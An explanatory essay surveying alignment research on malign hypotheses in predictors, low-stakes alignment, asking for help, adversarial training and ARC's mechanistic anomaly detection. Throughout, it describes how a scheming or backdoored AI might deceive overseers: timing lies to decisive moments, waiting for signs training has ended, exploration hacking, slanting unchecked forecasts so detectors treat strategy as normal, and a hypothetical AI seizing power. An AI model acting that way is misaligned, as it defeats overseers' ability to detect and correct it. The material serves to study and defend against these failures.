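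The counterexample is an ontology mismatch, in which the net that forecasts best either has no variable for the diamond or has a variable with the old name but a different meaning. The second case would be worse if nobody noticed, because people would keep giving confident answers.

The husky example doesn't show this problem, since the task in both D and D* is to identify a dog's breed. In the vault example, D consists of video, but the owner's question is about the diamond. Keeping the concept of a diamond does not in itself improve z's fit to D. The human prior does assign a lower probability to a net without diamonds, but a small improvement in fit on each of a great many videos would outweigh that penalty.

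One could try using gradient descent only for narrow subjects, such as how transistors behave, and leave people's broader picture of the world unchanged. Christiano and colleagues set this aside because they wanted a method that would still work if broad, incomprehensible models turned out to be far more useful. People could also search the new net for the part that corresponds to a diamond, but that is the original ELK problem.

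The method still has a place in their larger plan, which they illustrate with an AI called Cakey. Cakey learns to bake delicious cakes and eventually seizes power so that people will give every cake full marks. Instead of training Cakey, developers would use imitative generalization to search for instructions that let people, with AI help, bake equally good cakes. The best instructions might be opaque, such as advice to run a certain physics simulation, so people would need a solution to ELK to translate the simulation into facts about people and whether they are alive. They would use those facts to score possible futures, and a new model could then train on the scores.

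### From proposal to practice

Barnes called the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and said in a 2021 interview that none of the versions they had in mind seemed likely to work. The proposal still comes up. In June 2026, for instance, someone linked to Barnes's essay in a discussion of prompt optimization, which searches for written instructions that improve a language model's results. Prompt optimization resembles the search for a z made of text, but if it scores instructions only by results, it leaves out the human prior, which was supposed to exclude malign hypotheses.

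*Notes on Learning the Prior* asks, without answering, whether it is time to give up and work directly on understanding networks' weights. In a comment, Irving agreed that the basic difficulty was hard to avoid, because a network's statistical knowledge has to be simplified somehow before people can understand it. He saw two ways to remain safe. The simplified probabilities might be close enough to the truth for a safety margin to cover the difference. Or something like ELK might work, and developers could then restrict a model to acting only on knowledge people can read.

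## How many errors a malign hypothesis can afford

Nobody yet knows how to give a predictor a human prior, so a malign hypothesis may start with more weight than the honest one. It still loses weight whenever the data contradict one of its forecasts, which limits how many false forecasts it can make before it loses its influence on the predictions. For a Bayesian mixture, this limit follows from the bound on log loss.

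### Counting errors in bits

Suppose the true hypothesis is on the mixture's list with prior weight w, and that it is deterministic, so it gives a probability of 1 to whatever actually happens. Its own log loss is then zero. The mixture's total log loss can exceed this by at most log₂(1/w) bits. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the actual outcomes,

Σ −log₂ P(xₜ | earlier outcomes) ≤ log₂(1/w).

No term in the sum is negative, and a step where the mixture gives the actual outcome a probability of one half or less adds at least 1 bit. If w = 2^−30, or about one in a billion, there can be at most 30 such steps, however long the predictor runs. A step where the mixture gives the actual outcome a probability of one in 1,024 adds 10 bits, so there can be at most three of those.

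If the true process is partly random, the limit applies to how much the mixture's loss exceeds the true hypothesis's loss. Small distortions then add very little. Forecasting 51% for something that happens half the time adds about 0.0003 bits of loss on average, so 30 bits would cover roughly 100,000 such forecasts.

How much a single malign hypothesis can deviate depends on its lead over the honest one. Suppose these are the only two hypotheses, and the malign one starts with a lead of 10 bits, or 1,024 times the weight. Each time it deviates, it assigns the actual outcome a probability of 1/16 while the honest hypothesis assigns 1, so it loses 4 bits of its lead.

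| Checked deviations so far | Malign hypothesis's lead | Odds, malign to honest | Mixture's probability for the actual outcome at the next deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 bits | 1,024 to 1 | 6% |
| 1 | 6 bits | 64 to 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 2 bits | 4 to 1 | 25% |
| 3 | −2 bits | 1 to 4 | 81% |

After three deviations, the malign hypothesis has less weight than its competitor, so a fourth would barely mislead anyone. If each deviation instead lost it only 1 bit, it could make ten before the two had equal weight. It could also assign zero probability to the actual outcome in a single forecast, but that would eliminate it.

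Only checked forecasts count, because the update compares each forecast with an outcome. Suppose a malign hypothesis falsely forecasts thefts under nine safe plans, so the owner of the vault never runs them and those forecasts are never checked. If its forecast for the tenth plan is accurate, it can influence the owner's choices in this way every day for years without making an error that counts against it.

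### Many hypotheses that take turns

Spreading the errors over many malign hypotheses does not increase the mixture's total error. Suppose there are a billion deterministic hypotheses of equal weight, one of them true. The probability of the actual outcome falls to one half only if half of the remaining hypotheses are wrong at the same step, and that step eliminates them. Thirty such steps leave only the true hypothesis. A hypothesis that errs alone is eliminated without noticeably changing the forecast.

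A predictor that follows only its highest-weighted hypothesis can make far more errors. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) points out that such a predictor's errors tend to grow with 1/w, while errors in full Bayesian prediction tend to grow with log(1/w). In the worst case, each of the billion hypotheses deviates just when it becomes the highest-weighted one, and the predictor makes nearly a billion errors instead of 30.

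### When no single decision matters much

Thirty errors may be tolerable if none of them does much harm. Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) defines a subproblem of alignment around this condition. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model. This definition excludes situations in which AI systems could quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources.

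The formal version uses three quantities. U[t](y) is the expected total utility if the AI outputs y at step t and an aligned model makes every later decision. The stakes, ρ, are the largest difference that one output can make to U[t]. The latency, k, is the number of steps before retraining can account for a decision. The goal is for total utility over T steps to be within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would achieve, where O means "up to a constant factor".

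Suppose each decision can gain or lose at most $1 and retraining lags 100 decisions behind. Ignoring the constant, the permitted shortfall after 10,000 decisions is $1 × 100 × 100 = $10,000, which is everything at stake. After 100 million decisions, it is $1 million out of $100 million, or 1%. If a single decision could lose the whole $100 million, the guarantee would not rule out that loss.

Christiano argues that retraining can achieve this goal. He imagines replacing the aligned model's decisions with the actual ones, one at a time. The loss from each replacement is U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t]), where y* is the aligned output and y the actual one. Because U assumes aligned decisions from then on, these losses add up exactly to the total shortfall, which learning theorists call regret. Training on each new decision reduces the single-step losses directly. The model may make errors for a while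 when the kind of decision changes, but it adapts before they add up to much.

SGD provably keeps regret within a bound of this form for convex losses, which have no separate valleys where training can get stuck, but there is no such proof for neural networks. Christiano replies that if SGD cannot find the best network, this handicaps aligned and unaligned models alike, and that any satisfactory alignment method needs an explanation anyway of why the aligned model is not much harder to find. The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this.

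The argument assumes that the training signal measures U correctly. Suppose the vault held a million small diamonds and no plan could lose more than one. If the owner noticed each theft, retraining would soon stop the thefts. But if every thief left a convincing fake, a plan that lost a diamond would earn the same reward as one that protected it, so retraining would not stop the thefts. *Low stakes alignment* describes a similar danger in a world with so many safeguards that big changes take thousands of days. Things could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people do not understand. Low stakes therefore remove the need to anticipate every strange input, but people would still need to find out what the model knows.

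Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply the definition to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data center with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper before the developers reset the data center. Debate supplies the training signal, and training continues throughout deployment. Retraining corrects only behavior that occurs, so a model could avoid trying a highly rewarded strategy to prevent training from reinforcing it, which is called exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues' argument needs a guarantee against this, and they do not yet know how to get one.

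### When one error is enough

With a single diamond in the vault, only the first row of the table matters. The malign hypothesis loses 4 of its 10 bits when the real video shows an empty pedestal, but by then the thief has left, and even losing all its weight at that moment would not have prevented the theft. A limit of 30 errors in ten years of hourly forecasts is an excellent average, about one in 2,900, but it gives no protection against a hypothesis that can choose when to make them.

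Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, trace this gap to learning theory, nearly all of which assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. The usual aim is for total regret to grow more slowly than the number of steps. Regret of √T after T steps meets that aim. Between 10,000 and 100 million steps, the average falls from 1% to 0.01%, but the total rises from 100 to 10,000. Where errors are irreparable, Plaut and colleagues require the total to approach zero as the planned number of steps grows. They score an agent by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. With a risk of one in 1,000 per step, an agent has only a 5% chance of surviving 3,000 steps.

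An agent that learns only by trial and error cannot meet this standard, because any untried action might be the disastrous one. Plaut and colleagues therefore let the agent ask a mentor. They prove that, in general, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero can still do arbitrarily badly in the worst case, although the mentor could have avoided catastrophe with certainty. They get a positive result when the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning, and when an action the mentor considers right in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones.

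*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) follows the same principle. Its agent acts when its situation is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks for help. Applying this to the vault requires a way of describing plans that puts opening the service door at 3 p.m. far from opening it at 3 a.m., even though the written times differ by only one letter.

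### Provoking the error first

Developers can also try to make the error happen in training, where it does no harm. This is the purpose of adversarial training, which the builder proposed for the bank. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tested it on a filter meant to reject any story continuation in which somebody gets hurt. They looked for failures using unaided people, automatic paraphrasing and people with a rewriting tool. Training on those failures made the filter more robust to all three kinds of attack without making it worse on ordinary text.

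That case is favorable because readers can recognize an injury once they see it, and because there was no known reason to expect the filter's failures to be hidden. The model in the bank example would pass every test of this kind, because no tester can produce the factors that trigger its failure.

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), a post that introduced Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's work, Vanessa Kosoy and Evan Hubinger argued about how much this matters. Kosoy thought adversarial training did not have to find exponentially rare failures. If a system will run for a certain time, running it for that long in each of n synthetic worlds should reduce the chance of failure to the order of 1/n. Hubinger accepted this for a model that defects at random, but not for one that waits for a sign that training is over. Kosoy answered that no such sign would exist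 if developers trained the model entirely in synthetic worlds drawn from the same prior as the real one. Hubinger doubted that a model trained this way could compete with one that reads the internet, and internet text could provide such a sign by revealing the date.

Checking each important output before using it does not require predicting the trigger. Buhl and colleagues would train a copy of their agent as a checker, hold several debates about the finished research paper, and use the paper only if it passes every debate. If a false paper passed one debate 10% of the time and debates failed independently, it would pass three 0.1% of the time. But a paper with a flaw that no debater can find would pass all three.

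### Asking for help when hypotheses disagree

A Bayesian learner can use disagreement among its hypotheses as the warning. Cohen and colleagues use this to imitate a person safely. Their imitator ranks its hypotheses about the person by weight and uses every hypothesis whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and those above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it lets the person choose.

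The rule would work well on the service door if it were applied to forecasts. The malign hypothesis gives a 99% chance that the camera will show a diamond, and the honest one gives 2%. The lower of their two probabilities is 2% for a diamond and 1% for an empty pedestal, so the predictor would ask for help with the remaining probability of 97%. An α of 0.0001 tolerates a lead of about 13 bits for the malign hypothesis. If the lead were 10 bits, the honest hypothesis would have about 0.1% of the weight and would be included. If it were 20 bits, the honest hypothesis would drop out and the predictor would follow the malign one.

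The malign hypothesis can still deviate a limited number of times, but each deviation now leads to a person being asked instead of a false forecast. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) suggests a related rule for AI agents, "Don't do anything I mightn't do". In the vault, unlike in imitation, no person can supply the correct answer, because the owner does not know what the camera will show. The owner could refuse any plan on which the hypotheses disagree, but then a malign hypothesis could block good plans by disagreeing with the others.

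Cohen and colleagues prove that the true hypothesis stays in the group the imitator considers with probability at least 1 − α/w. For w = 2^−30, a 99.9% guarantee needs an α of about 10^−12. They also prove that questions become rarer over time, but the bound grows with 1/(wα³) and here comes to about 5 × 10^46, which is too large to be useful in practice. In a toy example with about half a million hypotheses, their imitator chose restaurants for a travel agency's clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly did not match their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of about 487 questions per run, and no client quit.

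### How many questions malign hypotheses could force

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano gives a hard case for this method with N hypotheses and N potentially catastrophic decisions. At one unknown decision, all the bad hypotheses favor the same catastrophic action and only the true one disagrees. At each of the others, a different bad hypothesis is the only one that disagrees with the right action. The learner can't tell whether the lone dissenting hypothesis is the true one, so it has to make a query every time. Christiano thought w might be below 2^(−10^14), so if N is about 1/w, the number of queries could be astronomical.

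Kosoy sketched a rule that improves on this when every hypothesis is deterministic and each answer is 0 or 1. Let ε be an upper limit on the total prior weight of malign hypotheses and δ a lower limit on the weight of the true one. The learner compares the total prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict each answer. If one answer leads by more than ε, it also leads among the harmless hypotheses, even if every malign hypothesis predicts it, so the learner gives that answer. The learner also gives an answer if all the surviving hypotheses predict it, and otherwise it asks.

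At first, each question eliminates about half of the remaining weight. Once that weight is close to ε, each question still eliminates at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more. The total is therefore about log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ questions, which is roughly 1,000 when ε = 2^−20 and δ = 2^−30. If malign hypotheses outweigh the true one by 100 bits, the total is about 10^30.

Christiano would not be surprised by a 100-bit difference in a model a trillion bits long, since that is one part in ten billion. Cohen guessed that the honest model would be shorter, because a treacherous one has to work out the truth and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a procedure can be longer than the program that finds it. Cohen and Hutter still argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that malign hypotheses would have no lead over a direct explanation of the same data. If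 the malign hypothesis in the table started 10 bits behind, it could never move the forecast by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

The number of questions needed also depends on when the malign hypotheses deviate. Cohen expected them to choose the same few important moments, so that one question would eliminate many of them. Spreading out would use up the questions the learner was willing to ask, but only the hypotheses that waited would benefit. Christiano thought competent ones would spread out anyway, because the learner would ask at any moment when many others deviated. If there were two billion of them and the learner could ask only a billion questions, at least one of the two billion best opportunities would have at least a 50% chance of going unchecked.

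### Where the budget could fail

The calculation in the table holds only if an honest hypothesis forecasts perfectly. If the honest one is only approximate, a malign hypothesis can make up the bits it loses by deviating. Suppose it forecasts ordinary footage better than the honest one by 0.01 bits per hour. It then gains 10 bits every 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, which offsets two or three more deviations that lose 4 bits each. The bound on the mixture's total error also grows, because it now includes the errors of the best hypothesis on the list. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that in many real settings no hypothesis will match the truth exactly, and leave that case to future work.

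Delays in checking are another weakness. If the owner makes a decision every hour but sees the real footage only once a day, a malign hypothesis can deviate 24 times before it first loses weight. Some decisions take years to check, and the budget does not limit errors before then.

The assumption that gradient descent resembles Bayesian updating is the hardest to assess. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano compared training a network to finding the single highest-weighted hypothesis, which would put networks under the much weaker 1/w limit. Hubinger thought most of the danger came from the ways gradient descent is not Bayesian. Kosoy suggested training a population of networks from different random starting points and measuring how well they agree. Hubinger expected networks from the same training process to behave alike, so they might all be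 wrong without the disagreement that would prompt a question.

Kosoy defended the comparison more generally in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, arguing that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have regret that vanishes in the limit relative to some natural prior. This would include deep reinforcement learning, although nobody can yet describe the prior. Until someone does, nobody can calculate w for a real network or know how large a budget of log₂(1/w) bits is.

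Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, avoid the calculation by counting predictors instead of bits. Their predictor estimates the probability of statements from a fixed dataset, and training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that giving it would add too much risk of harm. Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by training loss and prove that

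probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a billion. The argument for a tiny R is that the harms under consideration require the predictor to underestimate danger either in a coordinated way across many questions or by a very large amount. The argument does not cover harms from honest, uncoordinated mistakes.

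They apply the same reasoning to a predictor with a hidden optimizer inside. The optimizer would have to either reveal its aims in the system's explanations or keep up a rare pattern of errors. They conclude that their guarantee does not require a full solution to ELK. But a single goal can produce any number of coordinated errors, so such predictors may be less rare than a count of independent errors suggests. The theorem also measures harm relative to the Bayesian posterior that training is meant to match. If malign hypotheses dominate that posterior, perfect training will reproduce their forecasts.

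### Whether low stakes leave out the hard part

Many accounts of AI catastrophe involve abrupt and irreversible harm, and *Low stakes alignment* raises the objection that assuming low stakes dismisses the central concern. One reader added that, depending on where the difficulty lies, it may be a mistake to leave out inner alignment, the problem of a trained model having a goal of its own. A later commenter judged the low-stakes problem to be mostly solved, and noted that many accounts of AI risk now rely more on deceptive AI changing the world abruptly.

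Christiano replied that slow harm can also be very dangerous if nobody understands it, and that he could define the low-stakes problem precisely but did not quite know how to formulate the problem of catastrophes. He expected a solution to the low-stakes problem to help with catastrophes. Searching for failures requires a standard for what counts as failure, and treacherous behavior is a case where the model, in some sense, already knows about the problem. This is a good reason to start with low stakes. But a malign hypothesis does most of its damage by choosing one decisive moment, and Christiano's division of the problem offers only the hope that a method for finding out what a model knows would also work at that moment.

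## Detecting when a familiar output has an unfamiliar cause

In November 2022 ARC proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, a way to catch a false or misleading forecast without asking the predictor any questions. Developers would first collect cases where they trust that the diamond stayed in the vault, and find an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a diamond in those cases. When the predictor forecasts a diamond for a new plan, they would check whether the same explanation accounts for that forecast. If it doesn't, they would treat the plan as suspect.

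A video of a diamond that stays put is a very specific pattern, because millions of pixels have to match from frame to frame and several cameras must show the same object from different angles. Suppose the predictor simulates the vault's physics. In the trusted cases, its forecasts have this pattern because light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that barely changes. If a new plan leaves the diamond intact, the forecast has the same cause and the plan passes. If a thief makes the camera replay an old picture, the forecast looks the same, but light from those atoms no longer determines what the camera records. That explanation does not apply, so the owner rejects the plan.

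A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames would also fail the test, since the picture stays the same only because the thief copied the diamond well. ARC extends this to a replica that matches the diamond atom for atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small jolts can't dislodge them, but the swap is a huge disturbance that happens to leave everything as it was.

The explanation must refer to the predictor's own computation. The predictor does forecast diamonds because training rewarded accuracy, but that is equally true of every forecast it makes. ARC wants to find unusual processing, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. A plan can therefore pass even if it is strange, or fail even if it looks ordinary.

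ARC suggests a small test in the Game of Life. Two sensors sit on a 100-by-100 grid, 50 cells apart in each direction. In every trusted case, a single glider, a small pattern that moves diagonally, crosses both sensors, so the second detects a live cell 200 steps after the first. The method should raise an alarm if two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing.

### Explanations that new facts can overturn

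ARC does not expect anyone to prove that a complex predictor's forecasts follow from its weights, so the method needs something weaker than a proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu studied arguments that treat quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a connection (*Formalizing the presumption of independence*, 2022). They wanted a heuristic estimator, a procedure that turns such arguments into a best guess and revises the guess when given better arguments. A heuristic explanation is an argument of this kind that accounts for something a model does.

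Suppose that over a set of plans the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera 90% of the time, and the diamond's weight on a pressure plate 90% of the time. If the two are independent, it forecasts both together 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Then somebody points out that the predictor derives both from one variable, which records whether the diamond is there, so the two forecasts always agree. Their covariance, a measure of how far they vary together, is 0.09, and the corrected estimate is

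P(camera and plate) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.90.

The first figure was only a default, and another argument could also change the second. Here the explanation is the shared variable, which accounts for the 0.09 that assuming independence leaves out.

Christiano and colleagues left open their main problem of whether any estimator can accept sound arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones. Someone could make an estimate much too high by mentioning only the correlations that raise it.

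### Which causes count as normal

A real predictor may forecast a safe diamond for many reasons, and its explanation may include tampering even if no trusted case involved any. ARC's rule for this situation starts with a small number ε that is larger than the total share of bad causes. Any set of causes that covers at least 1 − ε of the trusted forecasts might be the complete set of good ones. A new case passes only if every such set covers it. With invented figures and ε = 0.1%, the rule works as follows:

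| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted forecasts | A new case with this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches it | 70% | Passes |
| A guard moves it and puts it back | 29.95% | Passes |
| The case survives an earthquake | 0.04% | Raises an alarm |
| Somebody tampers with the camera | 0.01% | Raises an alarm |

The last two causes together make up only 0.05%, so a set can leave out both and still qualify. The earthquake is therefore a false alarm. In ARC's more extreme example, a billion equally common causes keep the diamond in view and ε is one in a billion, so the rule cannot distinguish any one of them from tampering. ARC considered such errors manageable because developers could lower ε or ask for plans that resemble the normal mix. The rule also needs explanations that divide into parts like the terms of a sum, and it would be useless if developers could include or leave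 out individual cases at will.

False alarms are a more serious problem when a good plan works for a new reason. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, a clever defence against a thief is as unfamiliar as tampering. Vaniver, commenting on ARC's proposal, thought the typical important case would look like this. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, expected a false alarm whenever a robber used a slightly different drill, while colleagues thought only something more outlandish would cause one.

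ARC's tentative remedy is to look for the cause of the 0.09 covariance between the two sensors' readings, instead of the cause of each reading. With a clever defence, the camera and the plate still agree because both depend on the diamond being there, whereas with tampering they agree because the thief arranged both readings. ARC mostly set this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

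Matolcsi describes a later version that relies on tampering being fragile. Removing half the actions from an honest plan may lose the diamond, but the cameras will still agree, whereas removing half from a tampering plan may leave one camera showing a diamond and another an empty pedestal. This method fails when a thief is also attacking the cameras, because half of an honest defence would protect only some of them. ARC had no answer to that case when Matolcsi wrote about it in 2025.

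### A predictor that behaves well because it expects checks

ARC hoped that the method would also catch a strategic predictor, such as the video predictor whose goal is more paperclips. Filan (2023) and ARC's Mark Xu discussed in an interview both using the method to warn of such treacherous turns and the difficulty of relating anomalies inside a network to bad behaviour.

A strategic predictor is a difficult case because the same planning process may produce both its accurate forecasts and the later false one. ARC answers that the same parts of the model are at work, but their outputs vary for different reasons. In training, forecasts differ from plan to plan because the predictor's beliefs differ, while its decision to report those beliefs stays the same. After deployment, forecasts also differ because of its strategy.

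In the service door example, let b be 1 if the predictor believes the camera will show a diamond and 0 if not. Throughout training the forecast equals b, so b explains all the variation in the forecast. On the night of the theft, b is 0 but the forecast shows a diamond. If b explained this forecast, it would show an empty pedestal, so the forecast is an anomaly.

Matolcsi doubts that a schemer's betrayal would have an unfamiliar cause, since a schemer always does whatever will help it most in gaining power. The explanation "the predictor outputs whatever serves its goal" covers the training forecasts and the false forecast equally well. A narrower explanation would catch the betrayal but might also raise alarms in many harmless new situations.

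ARC's rule favours the narrower explanation, because a case must pass every acceptable set of causes. An explanation of the accurate forecasts in training has to include the reason accuracy served the predictor's goal, which is that somebody would compare the forecasts with the real video. That reason is missing on the night of the theft, so the deviation has a new cause even though it uses the same machinery. ARC's answer works if explanations can distinguish the two causes. They might not be able to if the predictor has no distinct step where it decides to be honest, and instead searches over possible videos for the most useful one.

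The predictor could also make its strategy part of the normal explanation. Suppose it slants some unchecked detail in 0.2% of the trusted forecasts, and developers set ε at 0.1%. A set of causes that leaves out strategy covers only 99.8% of the forecasts, which is below the required 99.9%. Every acceptable set therefore includes strategy, and the later betrayal may go undetected. Matolcsi thought it was probably impossible to collect diverse enough data without any such misbehaviour.

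ARC expected that an honest predictor that believes it is in a simulation would be an anomaly "for identical reasons". This seems less clear, because such a predictor reports its beliefs both in training and at the decisive moment. The method would have to separate its beliefs about the vault from its beliefs about the simulators. If the predictor attributes every video to simulators, the simulators are part of the normal explanation from the start.

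After an alarm, developers could shut the system down and retrain it on the case that caused the alarm. ARC acknowledged that this would not be enough if a brief shutdown could be disastrous, or if nobody could judge the case even after seeing the alarm.

ARC recommended first testing detectors on a network with a planted backdoor, which makes the network misbehave when it receives a secret trigger. Researchers then know that two mechanisms are present. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tried detectors on language models with deliberately added quirks. ARC also wanted harder cases that arise naturally. For instance, a character in a story may get a fact wrong either because the language model lacks the information or because it predicts that the character wouldn't know it.

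### Composite numbers that pass for primes

Even a perfect definition of what makes two causes different would be useless if nobody could quickly tell which cause had produced an output. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this problem using the Fermat test, a quick check for whether a number n is prime. The test uses a random number a smaller than n, and n passes if aⁿ divided by n leaves a remainder of a. Every prime passes. For example, if n = 7 and a = 2, then 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2. Most composite numbers fail after a few choices of a. If n = 15 and a = 2, the remainder is 8.

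A few composites, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because it has no repeated prime factor and subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. A prime n passes for a simpler reason, which is that its only prime factor is n, and n − 1 always divides n − 1.

Suppose an AI needs a prime with some other useful property and relies on the Fermat test. Suppose also that there are a million primes for every Carmichael number, but only one prime in a billion has the property, compared with one Carmichael number in ten. A random search among numbers that pass the Fermat test and have the property would return a Carmichael number about 99% of the time. In the vault, passing the test corresponds to a video of a safe diamond, a prime to a diamond that is really there, and a Carmichael number to tampering. Tampering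 may be rare among ordinary plans but common among those that meet the owner's other requirements.

Better tests for primes exist. The Rabin–Miller test starts from aⁿ⁻¹ and keeps halving the exponent. For n = 561 and a = 2, both 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. Since 2²⁸⁰ is the square of 2¹⁴⁰, 67² also leaves 1. If 561 were prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 would be 1 and 560, so 561 must be composite.

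ARC knew of no clear example of two causes that no efficient test could tell apart. But nobody had an automatic way to turn the Fermat test into one of the better tests, which people did not discover until the 1970s. Similarly, gradient descent might find a predictor that forecasts the video well but be unable to find a test that reveals tampering. The post gives a 20% chance that distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable in some precise sense that is strong enough to rule out tampering.

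If no such test exists, other approaches to alignment would fail too. No loss function would train a reporter to recognize tampering, and examining the network's internals would not reveal it either. Debate might still be safe, but the resulting systems might be much less capable than the dangerous ones. ARC lists some possible alternatives. Developers could make sensors so robust that fooling them is harder than protecting the diamond. They could settle for sensors that nobody could fool by accident, then check the system that proposes plans for signs of a deliberate attempt. Or they could try to define what it means for an AI to know what is going on, and check that theirs does.

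A malign predictor should be easier to catch than a Carmichael number in one respect, because to lie about the service door on purpose, it has to work out when lying would serve its goals. Some part of its computation therefore already distinguishes the night it lies from other nights, whereas the Fermat test has no step that identifies 561 as composite. Developers would still have to find that part, and the theorems on planted backdoors give a precise sense in which a network might conceal it.

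### Failures too rare to sample

ARC also wants to use explanations to estimate how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. Let M be the model, D a distribution of inputs, and C a detector that outputs 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 otherwise. The task is to estimate

Pr(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D,

when this probability is too small to measure by running the model. If developers can afford 10,000 runs and see no catastrophe, they can't tell whether the true rate is one in 100,000 or one in a trillion.

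ARC's *Competing with sampling* shows how knowing a network's structure could help estimate the probability of a rare output. Suppose a catastrophe detector outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the network finds that they are independent. The probability that the detector outputs 1 is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling the detector's output would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately would take only about three million.

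The assumption of independence can fail here too. Matolcsi imagines a model that becomes dangerous when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appears in two of every 10,000 prompts, assuming independence gives a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹² that a prompt has all three. But people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones, and this correlation comes from people, not from the network. ARC held that an estimate needs to include such a correlation only if the model represents it.

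*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) reports the first experiments, which ARC announced in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (2024). The experiments used transformers of one to four layers and replaced the catastrophe with a target token, a word or piece of a word that the network would rarely choose as its next output. Each method estimated how often the network would choose that token on inputs from a precisely defined distribution.

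They compared two kinds of method. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the target output, then corrects for how much the search raised their probability. If an input has a natural probability of one in a million and the search makes it come up half the time, each occurrence counts for only 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the values inside the network on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to the rare values that would produce the target. Activation extrapolation is closer to ARC's idea because it doesn't require anyone to find an input that causes the failure. Both methods did better than simple sampling, but importance sampling did best. Matolcsi regards this as an early negative result for ARC's approach.

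It also provides little information about a model with a hidden trigger. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a failure could be very rare among training inputs and become common later, so its probability matters even when it is tiny.

The bank example is harder still. If developers filled the payment reference with random 1,024-bit numbers, the chance that any one of them was a prime factor of a given 2,048-bit number would be below one in 10³⁰⁰. Even a perfect estimate of that chance would be so small that training to reduce it would hardly change the model. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledged this problem and hoped for a more sophisticated version of the method. Developers could try to find out the probability the model assigns to seeing the factors one day, but that would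 require solving ELK.

### Which facts need an explanation

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025) raises the more basic question of what an explanation should cover. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people did so in its training data, and nothing inside the model explains why they did. ARC would have to accept the pairing as a brute fact. But if it also accepted "the model behaves nicely whenever a prompt asks it to" as a brute fact, its explanations could not expose a deceptive model.

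Explaining too much is also a problem. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. A search for better explanations might use up its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never find the deception. In 2025, ARC planned to find a measure of quality that would direct the search to the right facts, but Matolcsi did not see how to construct one.

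Explanations that refer to goals raise another difficulty. We expect a shop to have food because its staff are competent and want to fill the shelves, even if we don't know where they get the food. An explanation of the vault could similarly say that the cameras show a diamond because a competent AI wants them to, but this would be just as true if the AI had tampered with the cameras.

ARC often studied an easier case with a slow, trusted model and a fast, untrusted one trained to give the same answers. An anomaly is any case where the two would disagree, and the task is to detect it without running the slow model. Matolcsi objects with an example from chess, in which the slow model searches every possible continuation and the fast one is a network that usually picks the same moves. It is hard to imagine matching parts of the network to parts of the search closely enough to notice when the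 network loses on purpose.

ARC recommended the series to its readers, and several people replied. One compared the search for explanations to SGD, which learns which facts to memorize and which to derive without anyone specifying them, and suggested that a suitable loss function for explanations might do the same. Matolcsi answered that SGD's preference for simple models does not necessarily rule out a schemer. Explanations would have to expose scheming even when that did nothing for the model's performance, and Matolcsi saw no way to get a "non-malign prior" that would ensure this. The problem Christiano raised about predictors in 2016 may therefore also arise in the search for explanations of them.

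An ARC researcher replied that a working theory of heuristic explanations would probably be useful even if these applications changed, but later agreed that no realistic use could avoid the question of brute facts. By then Matolcsi had put the chance that ARC's full plan would work at about 0%, while colleagues usually said 10–20%. *David Matolcsi's Shortform* acknowledges that 15 months at ARC might not have been enough for Matolcsi to understand the basics.

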